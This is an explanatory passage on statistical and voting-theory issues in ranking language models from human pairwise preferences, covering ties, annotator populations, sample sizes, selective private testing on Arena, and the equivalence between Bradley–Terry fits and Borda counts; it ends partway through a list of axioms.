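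If a person reports a tie whenever two utilities differ by less than a threshold, they can tie A with B and B with C and still prefer C to A. This happens, for example, when the utilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the threshold is 0.15. The pattern is reasonable for a person who can't distinguish small differences, but Huang and colleagues, who study AI judges, treat it as a contradiction and filter out prompts that produce many such inconsistencies.

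Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a principle known as Luce's choice axiom. For two models, it requires the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal π(A)/π(B), however many ties there are. Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule. If π(A) is 2, π(B) is 1 and ν is 3, A wins 40% of comparisons and B wins 14%, a ratio of 2.8 instead of 2. Davidson keeps the ratio fixed and assumes that the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, the square root of their product. This gives

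P(A wins) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B) + ν √(π(A) π(B)))

P(tie) = ν √(π(A) π(B)) / (π(A) + π(B) + ν √(π(A) π(B))).

Here ν can be any number from 0 upwards, and when ν = 2, two equally good models tie half the time. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) describes ν as a measure of how common ties are, which varies by application. In both statistical models, a tie becomes less likely as the gap between the scores grows.

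Davidson's model also supports giving ties half credit. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), if every pair meets equally often, the model produces the same ranking as a league table with two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss, where a tie earns half as much as a win.

The agreement depends on using the same ν for every pair. In the example with a common opponent, a Davidson model with one shared ν puts the 62–38 model ahead, as half credit does. If each pair has its own ν, frequent ties no longer count as evidence that two models are close. Only the ratio of wins to losses matters, so the 30–10–60 model moves ahead.

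Ameli and colleagues tested these models on Arena data from September 2024, which covered 129 chatbots. With a single ν, both models predicted ties badly. The typical error, weighted toward pairs with more votes, was 104 ties per pair for Rao–Kupper and 110 for Davidson. The researchers then gave each chatbot its own set of tie parameters and combined the two chatbots' parameters to get a ν for each pair. With 20 tie parameters per chatbot, the error fell to about 17 for both models.

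Much of this improvement came from overfitting. When the team fitted the models to 90% of the data and tested them on the rest, the version with 20 tie parameters per chatbot did about as badly as the original. Its errors were 66 and 73, compared with 67 and 70 for the original. The 20-parameter version has 2,709 parameters in total for only 3,455 pairs. Using ten tie parameters per chatbot roughly halved the original model's error.

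The choice of statistical model barely affected the ranking. Across 30 versions, including Bradley–Terry with half credit and with ties dropped, the lowest rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.96, which means any two rankings ordered at most 2% of chatbot pairs differently. The top chatbots kept their places, and most of the movement was further down. So the reversal in the table above is possible, but it was not common on Arena in 2024.

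Ties also matter in training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Meta discarded pairs of similar answers when it used DPO on Llama 3. Chen and colleagues tested this practice on translation and summarisation. Adding near-tied pairs to ordinary DPO worsened the results, because the method treats the marginally better answer as a clear winner. When they replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with Rao–Kupper's or Davidson's, they could add the same pairs without this loss. However, they identified the near-ties with automatic scores, so the experiment does not show how ties that people declare would affect training.

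### Why voters declare draws

Half credit and both tie models treat a draw as a sign that two models are close in quality. Tang and colleagues suspected that draws on Arena more often mean the question was easy. They went through about 160,000 votes on text, search and image-reading models in order, predicting each vote from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this with four rating systems, including Elo and Bradley–Terry, then repeated it without updating after draws.

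Ignoring draws when updating ratings improved predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though the test still included draws. The relative gains were small, averaging 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for Bradley–Terry. On the image data, for example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.96% to 47.46%. Leaving out the same number of updates at random did not help, so the gain came from leaving out draws in particular.

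The team then asked GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective prompts. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on draws. They were less common, by 4 to 11%, only in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps.

Lee found a much stronger link between ties and closeness than Tang and colleagues did. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all well-sampled pairs, but 21.1% among pairs with a margin of 10 points or less. The two studies measure closeness differently. Lee uses the votes between the two models, while Tang and colleagues use overall ratings, and models with similar ratings may still get lopsided votes when compared directly. Easy prompts and closeness between models may well both contribute to ties.

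A tie on an easy prompt can still be meaningful. If most of a chatbot's users ask questions that any model can answer, the choice of model makes little difference to them, and their ties correctly reflect this. But those ties are very weak evidence of which model is better at hard questions.

### How a tie button shifts power between groups

In the 80/20 example, the majority prefers A by 0.1 and the minority prefers B by 0.8. Suppose there is no noise and people report a tie whenever their two utilities differ by less than 0.2. Everyone in the majority then reports a tie. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, B scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60 and wins. Under a forced choice, A wins with 0.80.

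The table shows A's score in this population and in the other one from the opening section, where the majority prefers A by 0.8 and the minority prefers B by 0.1.

| Procedure | A's score where B is better on average | A's score where A is better on average |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tie button, half a win each | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Tie button, ties dropped | 0 | 1 |

Noiseless forced choices could not distinguish these populations, but a tie button does. Annotators who abstain roughly indicate that the choice matters little to them, so those with strong preferences have more influence on the result. With the button, the model with the higher average utility wins in both populations.

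This will not always happen, because the button only separates gaps above the threshold from gaps below it. If the minority preferred B by 0.3 instead of 0.8, A would be better on average by 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.02, but B would still win with 0.60. The result also depends on a threshold that nobody observes. If people noticed differences as small as 0.05, the majority would vote and A would win with 0.80 again.

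Noise makes the effect smaller. At β = 10, A had a win probability of 0.58 under a forced choice. With Rao and Kupper's threshold at the same utility gap of 0.2, A's score under half credit is 0.49, so B wins narrowly.

In the noiseless version, B wins only if more than three quarters of the majority abstain, which would make ties over 60% of all votes. Overall tie rates on Arena are well below this, although a particular pair of models could have more ties than average. A tie button on a public site is therefore more likely to narrow a majority's lead than to overturn it.

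A defender of forced choice can also reply that a declared tie is poor evidence of a weak preference. The voter may have been in a hurry, or may have typed a prompt too easy to separate the models. Tang and colleagues' results support the second explanation, but they did not study haste, and nobody asked the voters for their reasons. If everyone is equally likely to press the tie button out of haste, all scores move towards one half and the winner stays the same. The winner could change if one group hurries more than another, or if younger and older voters use the button differently. If the majority in the example were merely impatient, B could win even though its supporters cared no more about the choice than the majority did.

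## Who the annotators are and how many are asked

A win probability depends on the population of annotators, so it can change even if the two models and each person's utilities stay the same. In the 80/20 example, A wins 80% of noiseless comparisons because four in five annotators belong to the majority. If the developer recruited in a region where 60% of people needed B's better handling of their language, B would win 60% of them.

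### Where annotators come from

Developers usually pay for the labels they train on. The annotators may be contractors (about 40 worked on InstructGPT), crowdworkers who do short tasks online, or experts the developer has screened for knowledge of a subject.

Public sites rely on volunteers. Arena lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users among its voters, but gives no proportions. The French government runs a similar site, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe in *compar:IA*. The site opened in October 2024 to gather preferences from French speakers, who are scarce in most public datasets, and by February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes. About 89% of the prompts are in French.

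Visitors to compar:IA don't need an account, and the site records nothing about their age, job or education. Termignon and colleagues think its users are more interested in AI than most people. Many are students. Nearly a third of the prompts are about science, technology or education, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through a national course in digital skills. If they do, the site's leaderboard could change even if the models stay the same.

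Volunteers also choose what to ask. Termignon and colleagues suspect that people on such sites type short prompts to test the models, and avoid confidential work questions because the site may publish them. A lawyer who votes on compar:IA may therefore be comparing two answers about a recipe. Her vote would then be little help in choosing a model for contracts, even if the site had plenty of lawyers.

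A third approach is to recruit people by demographic group. HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the recruitment company Prolific, is the largest example covered here.

### Counting votes and counting people

Arena lets visitors vote as often as they like and its leaderboard counts votes, so a frequent visitor has more influence than an occasional one. Suppose that 900 people vote once each and 60% of them choose model A, while 100 enthusiasts vote 20 times each and choose A 30% of the time. Model A wins with 57% if each person counts equally, but loses with 39% if each vote counts equally, because the enthusiasts cast 2,000 of the 2,900 votes.

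An analyst can give each person equal weight by dividing each vote by the number of votes that person cast. This requires recognising returning visitors, and compar:IA keeps only short-term session identifiers. Giving each vote equal weight is also defensible if frequent voters are frequent users, since the choice of model affects them more often. But someone who enjoys testing chatbots on Arena does not necessarily use one more at work.

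Repeated votes from the same person also make a result less certain than the same number of independent votes would. If each person casts m votes and any two votes by the same person have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent votes. With ten votes each and a correlation of 0.1, 4,900 votes are as informative as about 2,600 independent ones. In the noiseless 80/20 example, a person always gives the same answer about A and B, so the correlation is 1 and ten votes from one annotator are as informative as one.

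### Reweighting by group

If a site knows which group each voter belongs to, it can correct for having too many of one group and too few of another. Statisticians call this post-stratification. The analyst calculates A's win rate p in each group, then averages the win rates using each group's share w of the target population:

reweighted win probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Suppose model A wins 55% of votes against model B from people under 55 and 35% from older people. On a site where 90% of votes come from the younger group, A wins with 53%. If the younger group makes up only 60% of the target population, A's reweighted share is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.47, so B wins.

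This correction makes the result less precise. The older group cast a tenth of the votes but now has 40% of the weight, so chance variation among a few older voters has a large effect. In this example, 1,000 reweighted votes are about as precise as 500 votes from a sample with the right proportions.

Reweighting cannot correct for anything a site does not record. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that compar:IA can't reweight its votes. Even if a site recorded ages, its older visitors might be unlike most older people, and giving their votes more weight would then magnify the error. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, Arena's reweighting corrects for showing some models more often than others. It doesn't adjust for who votes.

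Someone also has to choose the target population. A country's adults are a natural choice for a public service, but a company that sells a coding assistant may care only about programmers.

### HUMAINE: the same models, ranked by different groups

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers all work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so has an interest in showing that recruitment matters. They set quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation in each country, and paid participants £9 an hour.

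Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked a winner or declared a tie on four specific qualities and then overall. The team used a program to detect careless answers and removed fewer than 1.6% of participants. People could take part more than once, but the dataset's 119,890 judgments, at five per comparison, amount to about 24,000 comparisons. Few people must have repeated, so the number of comparisons in HUMAINE is close to the number of participants.

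Petrova and colleagues fitted a version of Davidson's tie model in which each model has a general score plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. For the overall ranking, they averaged the adjustments using population shares:

population score = general score + (1/√3) × (average age adjustment + average ethnic adjustment + average political adjustment)

The factor 1/√3 keeps three adjustments combined on roughly the same scale as a single one. The researchers say the shares come from census data, but neither country's census includes a question about party affiliation, so the political shares presumably have another source.

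Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In the United States, Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among people aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Gemini came first among the older group in both countries, so a developer choosing between the two models by these rankings would pick Magistral for young Americans and Gemini for older ones.

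Some of this movement is probably chance. Each group made roughly 2,000 comparisons, so each model appeared only about 130 to 190 times per group. Many of the lower-ranked models scored too close together to separate, and a small change in score can move one of them several places. But chance affects the ethnic and political groups too, so the larger figure for age is fairly good evidence that age matters more than ethnicity or politics. The reason is less clear. People chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have ranked the models differently because they asked different questions.

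Ties on the overall question rose with age, from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those 55 and over. If an analyst dropped all ties, the oldest group would lose only about 3% of its weight relative to the youngest. The type of question affected ties far more than age did. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were tied, probably because few everyday conversations test those qualities.

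The formula also assumes that the adjustments add together, so that being over 55 changes a person's preferences in the same way whatever their ethnicity or politics. Petrova and colleagues checked this indirectly, using tie rates. Particular combinations of traits accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates, depending on the country and the pair of traits. The highest figure, for ethnicity and politics in Britain, is unreliable because some combinations were rare, with only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK.

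The study covers two countries, and people who sign up for paid online research are a self-selected group. Prolific's *HUMAINE* page describes a live version of the leaderboard whose participants also come from other regions, including Asia-Pacific and the Middle East.

### Do experts and crowdworkers pick different winners?

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares crowdworkers with experts on the same material. Its main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed about half the time, so a "majority" of two often depends on how the analyst breaks ties. Jha avoided this by using only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too.

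The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these items, counting ties as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. A second dataset, with 246 usable items, compares the creators of a benchmark with experts they recruited. Those two pools named opposite winners on 8.5% of the items. Yet in both datasets, the two pools ranked the six models in the same order.

Whether expertise explains the opposite winners is less clear. Two people are a very small sample, and two pairs drawn from the same population will sometimes choose opposite winners by chance. If 82% of people in both pools preferred the same answer on every item, and nobody declared a tie, the winners would still be opposite on about 9% of the items where both pairs were unanimous. Jha does not report how often two pairs of crowdworkers choose opposite winners, which is needed to rule out chance.

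Some separate evidence suggests that the pools differ. Jha asked three language models to judge the same comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. These figures include only items on which the model gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places. With all items included, the differences were smaller, and two were no longer statistically clear.

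Jha also checked whether the method of settling splits affects the result. The table shows five methods, four of them applied to all 10,461 comparisons. The last three methods settle a split by choosing whichever of the two labels comes first in the list.

| How to settle a split within a pool | Opposite winners | Models that change place |
|---|---|---|
| Use only items where both pools are unanimous | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
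| Count the split as a tie | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then B, then tie | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The first two rows almost certainly describe the same 260 or so comparisons, divided by different totals. The last row shows that an arbitrary rule can reorder most of a leaderboard. Jha treats this reordering as an artefact, because the dataset favours answer B by 1.78 to 1 and the opposite rule, in the row above, does not change the ranking.

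The ranking stayed the same partly because reversals in opposite directions cancel out and partly because the models were fairly far apart. Changing the pool moved each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap only if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them, and Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart, so each neighbouring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance of at least one swap among the nine pairs would be 1 − 0.8⁹, or roughly the 0.86 that Jha reports. For 20 models, the chance is 0.9997.

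This calculation probably matches the real data only by coincidence. Jha trusts it because it gives 28% for six models, and resampling the real comparisons also changed the ranking 28% of the time. But the formula assumes evenly spaced models. The real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and with those gaps it gives roughly 60%. Jha also estimates that the closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, which is more than 28%, so the two calculations must measure different things. The formula also assumes that the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, and six models are too few to test this properly.

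The 0.86 is therefore a rough guess, though crowded leaderboards are surely easier to reorder. It is also the chance of a swap anywhere on the board. For a developer who only wants the top model, the chance of a swap that matters is closer to the 20% for a single pair.

Individual labels matter more in training, because a reward model learns from each comparison separately. Jha suspects that changing the pool of annotators would change what such a model learns, but did not train one to test this.

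### How many labels it takes

Even with the right population, a small lead takes many comparisons to detect. Suppose A's true win probability is 52%, and a developer wants to distinguish it from 50%. With n independent labels, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true rate has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away. So

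0.02 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n,

which gives n = (2.80 × 0.5 / 0.02)² = 4,900.

Lee gives the general formula, in which halving the lead quadruples the number of labels needed. The table applies the formula to four win rates, excluding ties.

| True win rate | Labels for an 80% chance of detection | Labels for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
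| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Arena lists a public model after at least 1,000 votes, and typically more. With 1,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so many small improvements would go undetected. Lee points out that a developer who finds no significant difference has often collected too few labels, and shouldn't conclude that the models are equally good.

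Lee looked at how common small leads are among 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. Six pairs, or 17.6%, had a win rate within 10 points of even. Their median lead was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 labels to detect with 90% probability. Six pairs is a small sample, and pairs that people compare this often may not be typical. On a site for comparing code, 41% of pairs were within 10 points of even.

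Lee proves that choosing prompts cleverly can't save many labels when one model's advantage is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt. If the advantage is concentrated in a few kinds, a small pilot can find them and the developer can collect the remaining labels there. Lee also argues that differences are easier to detect on a curated benchmark, which has a fixed set of questions, than in open-ended chat. Results did vary less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, the benchmark in the study, but the median lead there was 28.5 points, compared with 32.1 on Arena. Arena's leads were also larger among the closest pairs.

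All these figures assume independent labels. Lee tested this assumption by allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt, and found almost none. But Arena visitors rarely type the same prompt, so the test was unlikely to find much correlation. It also doesn't account for repeated votes by the same person.

More labels also can't make up for asking the wrong people. With 4,900 labels, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, but in Jha's data, replacing crowdworkers with experts typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 points. More labels from either pool would not remove that difference.

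### Picking the best of many private tests

A company can also gain points by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 unreleased versions on Arena leading up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten over roughly the same period. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

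Each version's measured score is its true score plus an error that depends on which voters and prompts it got. The errors average zero across all versions, but the version with the highest measured score tends to have a positive error. If the versions are identical, the winner's entire lead over the average is due to chance. The expected lead is the standard error multiplied by a number that grows slowly with the number of versions: 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and about 2 for 27.

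Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting the same model to Arena's image-reading leaderboard twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. Arena is right, but this noise is also why selection inflates scores, because a company can publish whichever score happens to be higher. The reported margins imply a standard error of about 11 points. At that level, the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high on average, enough to predict a 53% win rate against an equally good model.

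The two sides disagree about the size of the effect in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that differ in quality. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in their summary but about 50 points for 20 in their main text, although testing more versions should increase the gain. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and the gain depends directly on that spread. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible, because the standard error with 3,000 votes is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical versions would then gain around 14.

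Arena also argues that the effect disappears as new people vote on the released model. Scoring the model only on new votes does remove the effect of luck, because the company chose the version before anyone cast them. If the site pools old and new votes, the inflation shrinks more slowly, and is still half its original size when there are as many new votes as old ones. Arena now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It has not adopted Singh and colleagues' stronger recommendation to publish the score of every version tested. Under the April 2026 policy, companies can still test several versions and see the results privately.

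Both Arena and the paper's contributors have a stake in the dispute, since many of the contributors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions of a model, while Arena says that the option was open to everyone and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

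Part of the gain from private testing is real and lasting. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may reflect a true difference in how much Arena's voters liked them. Arena considers it good that its site helps companies find their best model, but "best" here means the model that Arena's visitors prefer. The Llama 4 version that Meta entered was, in Arena's words, "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and added the publicly available version to the leaderboard separately.

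## How labels are combined into a ranking of models

With two models, the one that wins more than half of the comparisons ranks first. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same ranking, because it sets the winner's score minus the loser's to the logarithm of the winner's odds, which is positive exactly when the win rate is above 50%. With three or more models, the analyst has to reconcile several majorities, and reasonable methods can produce different winners from the same votes.

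Suppose that one company offers model A, and another offers model B and a smaller, weaker version of it called C. Annotators choose without noise. Sixty per cent of them like A's style best and rank the models A, B, C. The other 40% prefer the style of B and C, and rank them B, C, A. These are the win probabilities of the model in each row:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
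| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – |

### Fitting one score per model

To fit a Bradley–Terry model, the analyst looks for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Write s(i) for the score of model i, w(i,j) for the number of times i beat j, and n(i,j) for the number of times the two met. Each win of i over j has probability σ(s(i) − s(j)). If the votes are independent, the probability of all of them together, called the likelihood, is the product of these terms. Its logarithm is easier to work with:

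log-likelihood = sum over all i and j of w(i,j) × log σ(s(i) − s(j)).

At the best scores, a tiny change in any one score leaves the log-likelihood unchanged. Write σ for σ(s(i) − s(j)). Raising s(i) slightly adds 1 − σ for every win over j and subtracts σ for every loss to j. The net effect of the comparisons with j is

w(i,j) × (1 − σ) − (n(i,j) − w(i,j)) × σ = w(i,j) − n(i,j) × σ.

These effects must sum to zero over all of model i's opponents, so

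total observed wins of i = sum over j of n(i,j) × σ(s(i) − s(j)).

The right-hand side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for model i. Fitting therefore adjusts the scores until each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

The win totals can match even if the results for individual pairs do not. With 100 comparisons per pair, A has 120 wins, B has 140 and C has 40. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set A's score to 0. The best fit then gives B a score of 0.31 and C a score of −1.24.

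| Contest | Observed wins | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 42 |
| A over C | 60 | 78 |
| B over C | 100 | 82 |

Every prediction is off by 18, and the fit wrongly predicts that B will beat A. But A's predicted wins still sum to 120.

Sometimes no set of finite scores fits the votes best. If a model has never lost, raising its score always makes the votes more probable, so its score grows without limit. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) restates a condition that goes back to Zermelo: if comparisons link all the models, directly or indirectly, finite scores exist when a chain of wins leads from each model to every other. Analysts usually avoid the problem by adding a small penalty for large scores. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) uses a very small penalty by default and a larger one if the calculation fails or the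 comparisons don't link all the models.

### Why the result is a Borda count

In 1781 Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a way to count ballots on which voters rank all the candidates. A candidate gets one point for each rival ranked below it, so with m candidates the first gets m − 1 points and the last gets none. Dividing a candidate's total by the maximum possible total gives its average win probability against the other candidates, which is its Borda score. The score is 0.6 for A, (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 for B, and 0.2 for C.

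Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair of models meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models in exactly the order of their Borda scores. Rajkumar and Agarwal had published a similar result in 2014. The proof takes only a few lines. Divide the condition on wins by the number of comparisons per pair:

sum over the other models j of σ(s(i) − s(j)) = (m − 1) × Borda score of i.

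Now add 1/2 to both sides. Since σ(0) = 1/2, this amounts to including model i among its own opponents, so the sum on the left now runs over all the models. Define G(t) as the sum of σ(t − s(j)) over all models j. Then

G(s(i)) = 1/2 + (m − 1) × Borda score of i.

Because G is the same increasing function of t for every model, one model has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

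This argument doesn't assume that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry formula describes. Even if they disagree with each other or choose without noise, the fitted scores still rank the models by Borda count. Penalizing large scores doesn't change the order either. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a scorer on simulated comparisons from a mixed population, and its scores closely followed the Borda scores.

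### When some pairs meet more often than others

Arena does not show every pair of models equally often. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the site changes the probability of showing each pair as models arrive and retire. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours pairs for which another vote would most reduce the uncertainty. In practice, the site concentrated on pairs of models of similar strength.

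Without a correction, this choice could decide the winner. In the example, B ranks first if all three pairs are compared equally often. If A and B are compared more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A ranks first, even though no annotator's preferences have changed. The extra votes give that pair more weight, so the fitted scores put A and B in the right order but match the results for the other pairs less well.

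Arena therefore divides the weight of each vote by the probability of showing its pair of models. A vote on a pair shown 1% of the time counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair shown 10% of the time. Every pair then has the same total weight on average, and the ranking is again the Borda order. But a few votes on a rare pair can have a large effect.

Equal weights also prevent a reversal in which two sets of votes each put A above C but put C above A when combined. Noothigattu and colleagues construct an example in which A beats C by 6 votes to 4 in both sets. In the first set, C also beats B by 100 to 1, and A never meets B. In the second, B beats A by 100 to 1, and B never meets C. When the sets are combined, C's wide margin over B and B's wide margin over A outweigh A's narrow direct win over C. This can't happen to a Bradley–Terry ranking if every pair has equal weight within each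 set, because a model's Borda score on the combined data is then an average of its two separate scores.

Chiang and colleagues calculated their margins of error with sandwich standard errors, which work in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. An AI model's published rank is one plus the number of models whose entire range of scores, after allowing for the margin of error, lies above its own. If three models score 1,400, 1,396 and 1,380, each give or take 5 points, the first two share first place and the other is third.

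### How a majority favourite can lose

In the example, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. This makes A the Condorcet winner, the model that beats every other in a majority of head-to-head comparisons. But B ranks first, with a Borda score of 0.7 to A's 0.6, because everyone prefers B to C, while only 60% of people prefer A to C.

If the site removes C, A ranks first because it beats B 60 to 40, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. The second company thus has a reason to keep its weaker model on the leaderboard, because C raises B's average more than A's. With four models like C, B's score would be (0.4 + 4)/5 = 0.88, while A's would stay at 0.6.

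Some voting rules avoid this by eliminating weak candidates and counting again. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares two of them with other ranking methods. Nanson's rule, from 1883, repeatedly removes every candidate with a below-average Borda score and recalculates the scores of the rest. Baldwin's rule, from 1926, removes only the lowest scorer each time. Both remove C here and then choose A. They never eliminate a Condorcet winner, because its win probability against every rival is above one half, so its Borda score is always above the average of one half.

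It isn't obvious that A should win, however. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Someone looking for a model that few users dislike could reasonably choose B. Someone who believes in majority rule will object that 60% of people rank A first and don't get it. Which model has the higher average utility depends on how strongly people feel, which their rankings don't record.

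Noothigattu and colleagues estimated how often the two principles conflict. They drew random win rates for three models such that A beat B and C, and B beat C. The Bradley–Terry fit departed from the majority order in 16.6% of cases. The Borda equivalence explains this figure, since it gives an exact probability of one in six when the numbers of comparisons are equal. In half of these cases, the fit ranks B first instead of A. This happens when B's lead over C, measured from 50%, is more than A's lead over C plus twice A's lead over B. In the example, B leads C by 50 points and A leads each of the others by 10, so the fit ranks B first because 50 is more than 10 + 2 × 10 = 30.

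Real models don't have random win rates, so the 16.6% is not an estimate for Arena. A model that most people prefer to B will usually do at least as well as B against C, and the fit then ranks it above B. In the example, the fit goes against the majority because C appeals to the same minority as B.

### Voting strategically

The 60% can get A into first place by lying about B and C. If they all claim to rank the models A, C, B, the scores become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B. A still wins if only some of them lie, provided that more than a third of them (a fifth of all annotators) vote for C over B.

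This lie can backfire if the other 40% expect it and claim to rank the models C, B, A. Then C wins with 0.7, ahead of A with 0.6 and B with 0.2. The minority prefers this to a win for A, but everyone thinks C is worse than B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who train a reward model have the same incentive. Someone who badly wants a chatbot to give one kind of answer might rate the closest competing answer below answers that are obviously worse.

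Only some votes are worth falsifying. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that an extra vote for A over B raises A's fitted score relative to every other model, not only B. A voter who wants her favourite to come first should therefore vote for it whenever it appears. The temptation is to lie about pairs that do not include it. (If her favourite has no chance, she may also want to vote against it to help her second choice.)

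Other voting rules have the same general problem. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem from the 1970s, which shows that with at least three options, people can gain by misreporting their preferences under broad classes of rules, unless a single voter decides everything.

But some rules are harder to manipulate than others. Gordienko and colleagues treat the tests in a benchmark as voters and ask how many of them a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top. With 24 tests and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tests when they ranked models by average win rate, which gives the Borda order, and 12 when they used pairwise majorities. This result favours Borda, but they studied only developers raising their own model, not pushing one rival below another as in the example.

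On Arena, a strategic voter would first have to recognise the anonymous models, perhaps from their style. Chiang and colleagues also propose a test to identify visitors whose votes look unlike earlier votes on the same pairs. The test might detect someone who keeps choosing C over B, but it could also flag someone who votes honestly and has unusual tastes.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Sometimes no model beats all the others. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, give the classic example. A third of the population ranks three options A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, so every ranking contradicts at least one of the three majorities.

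The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same score, since each has a Borda score of 1/2. The equal scores fairly summarize overall support but don't show the disagreement.

A cycle causes more trouble for a developer who tests each new model only against the current one. Suppose the current model is B, and two thirds of users prefer A, so the developer releases A. Later, two thirds prefer C to A, so it releases C. If it then tests the old B against C, two thirds prefer B, and the developer returns to B even though most users preferred each new release to the one it replaced. A developer could instead pick among the three at random, and a voting rule called a maximal lottery makes this idea precise.

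Xiao and colleagues cite a result that even with three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. But a cycle among three mediocre answers doesn't matter to a developer if a fourth answer beats all of them.

### When the score depends on features

The proof of the Borda equivalence assumes that each option can have any score. A leaderboard meets this assumption because it scores each model separately. A reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it must calculate scores from the answers' features.

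Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. Each annotator also ranks answers by a weighted sum, with weights of their own. Ge and colleagues then ask whether the fitted scores meet two requirements from the theory of voting:

- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
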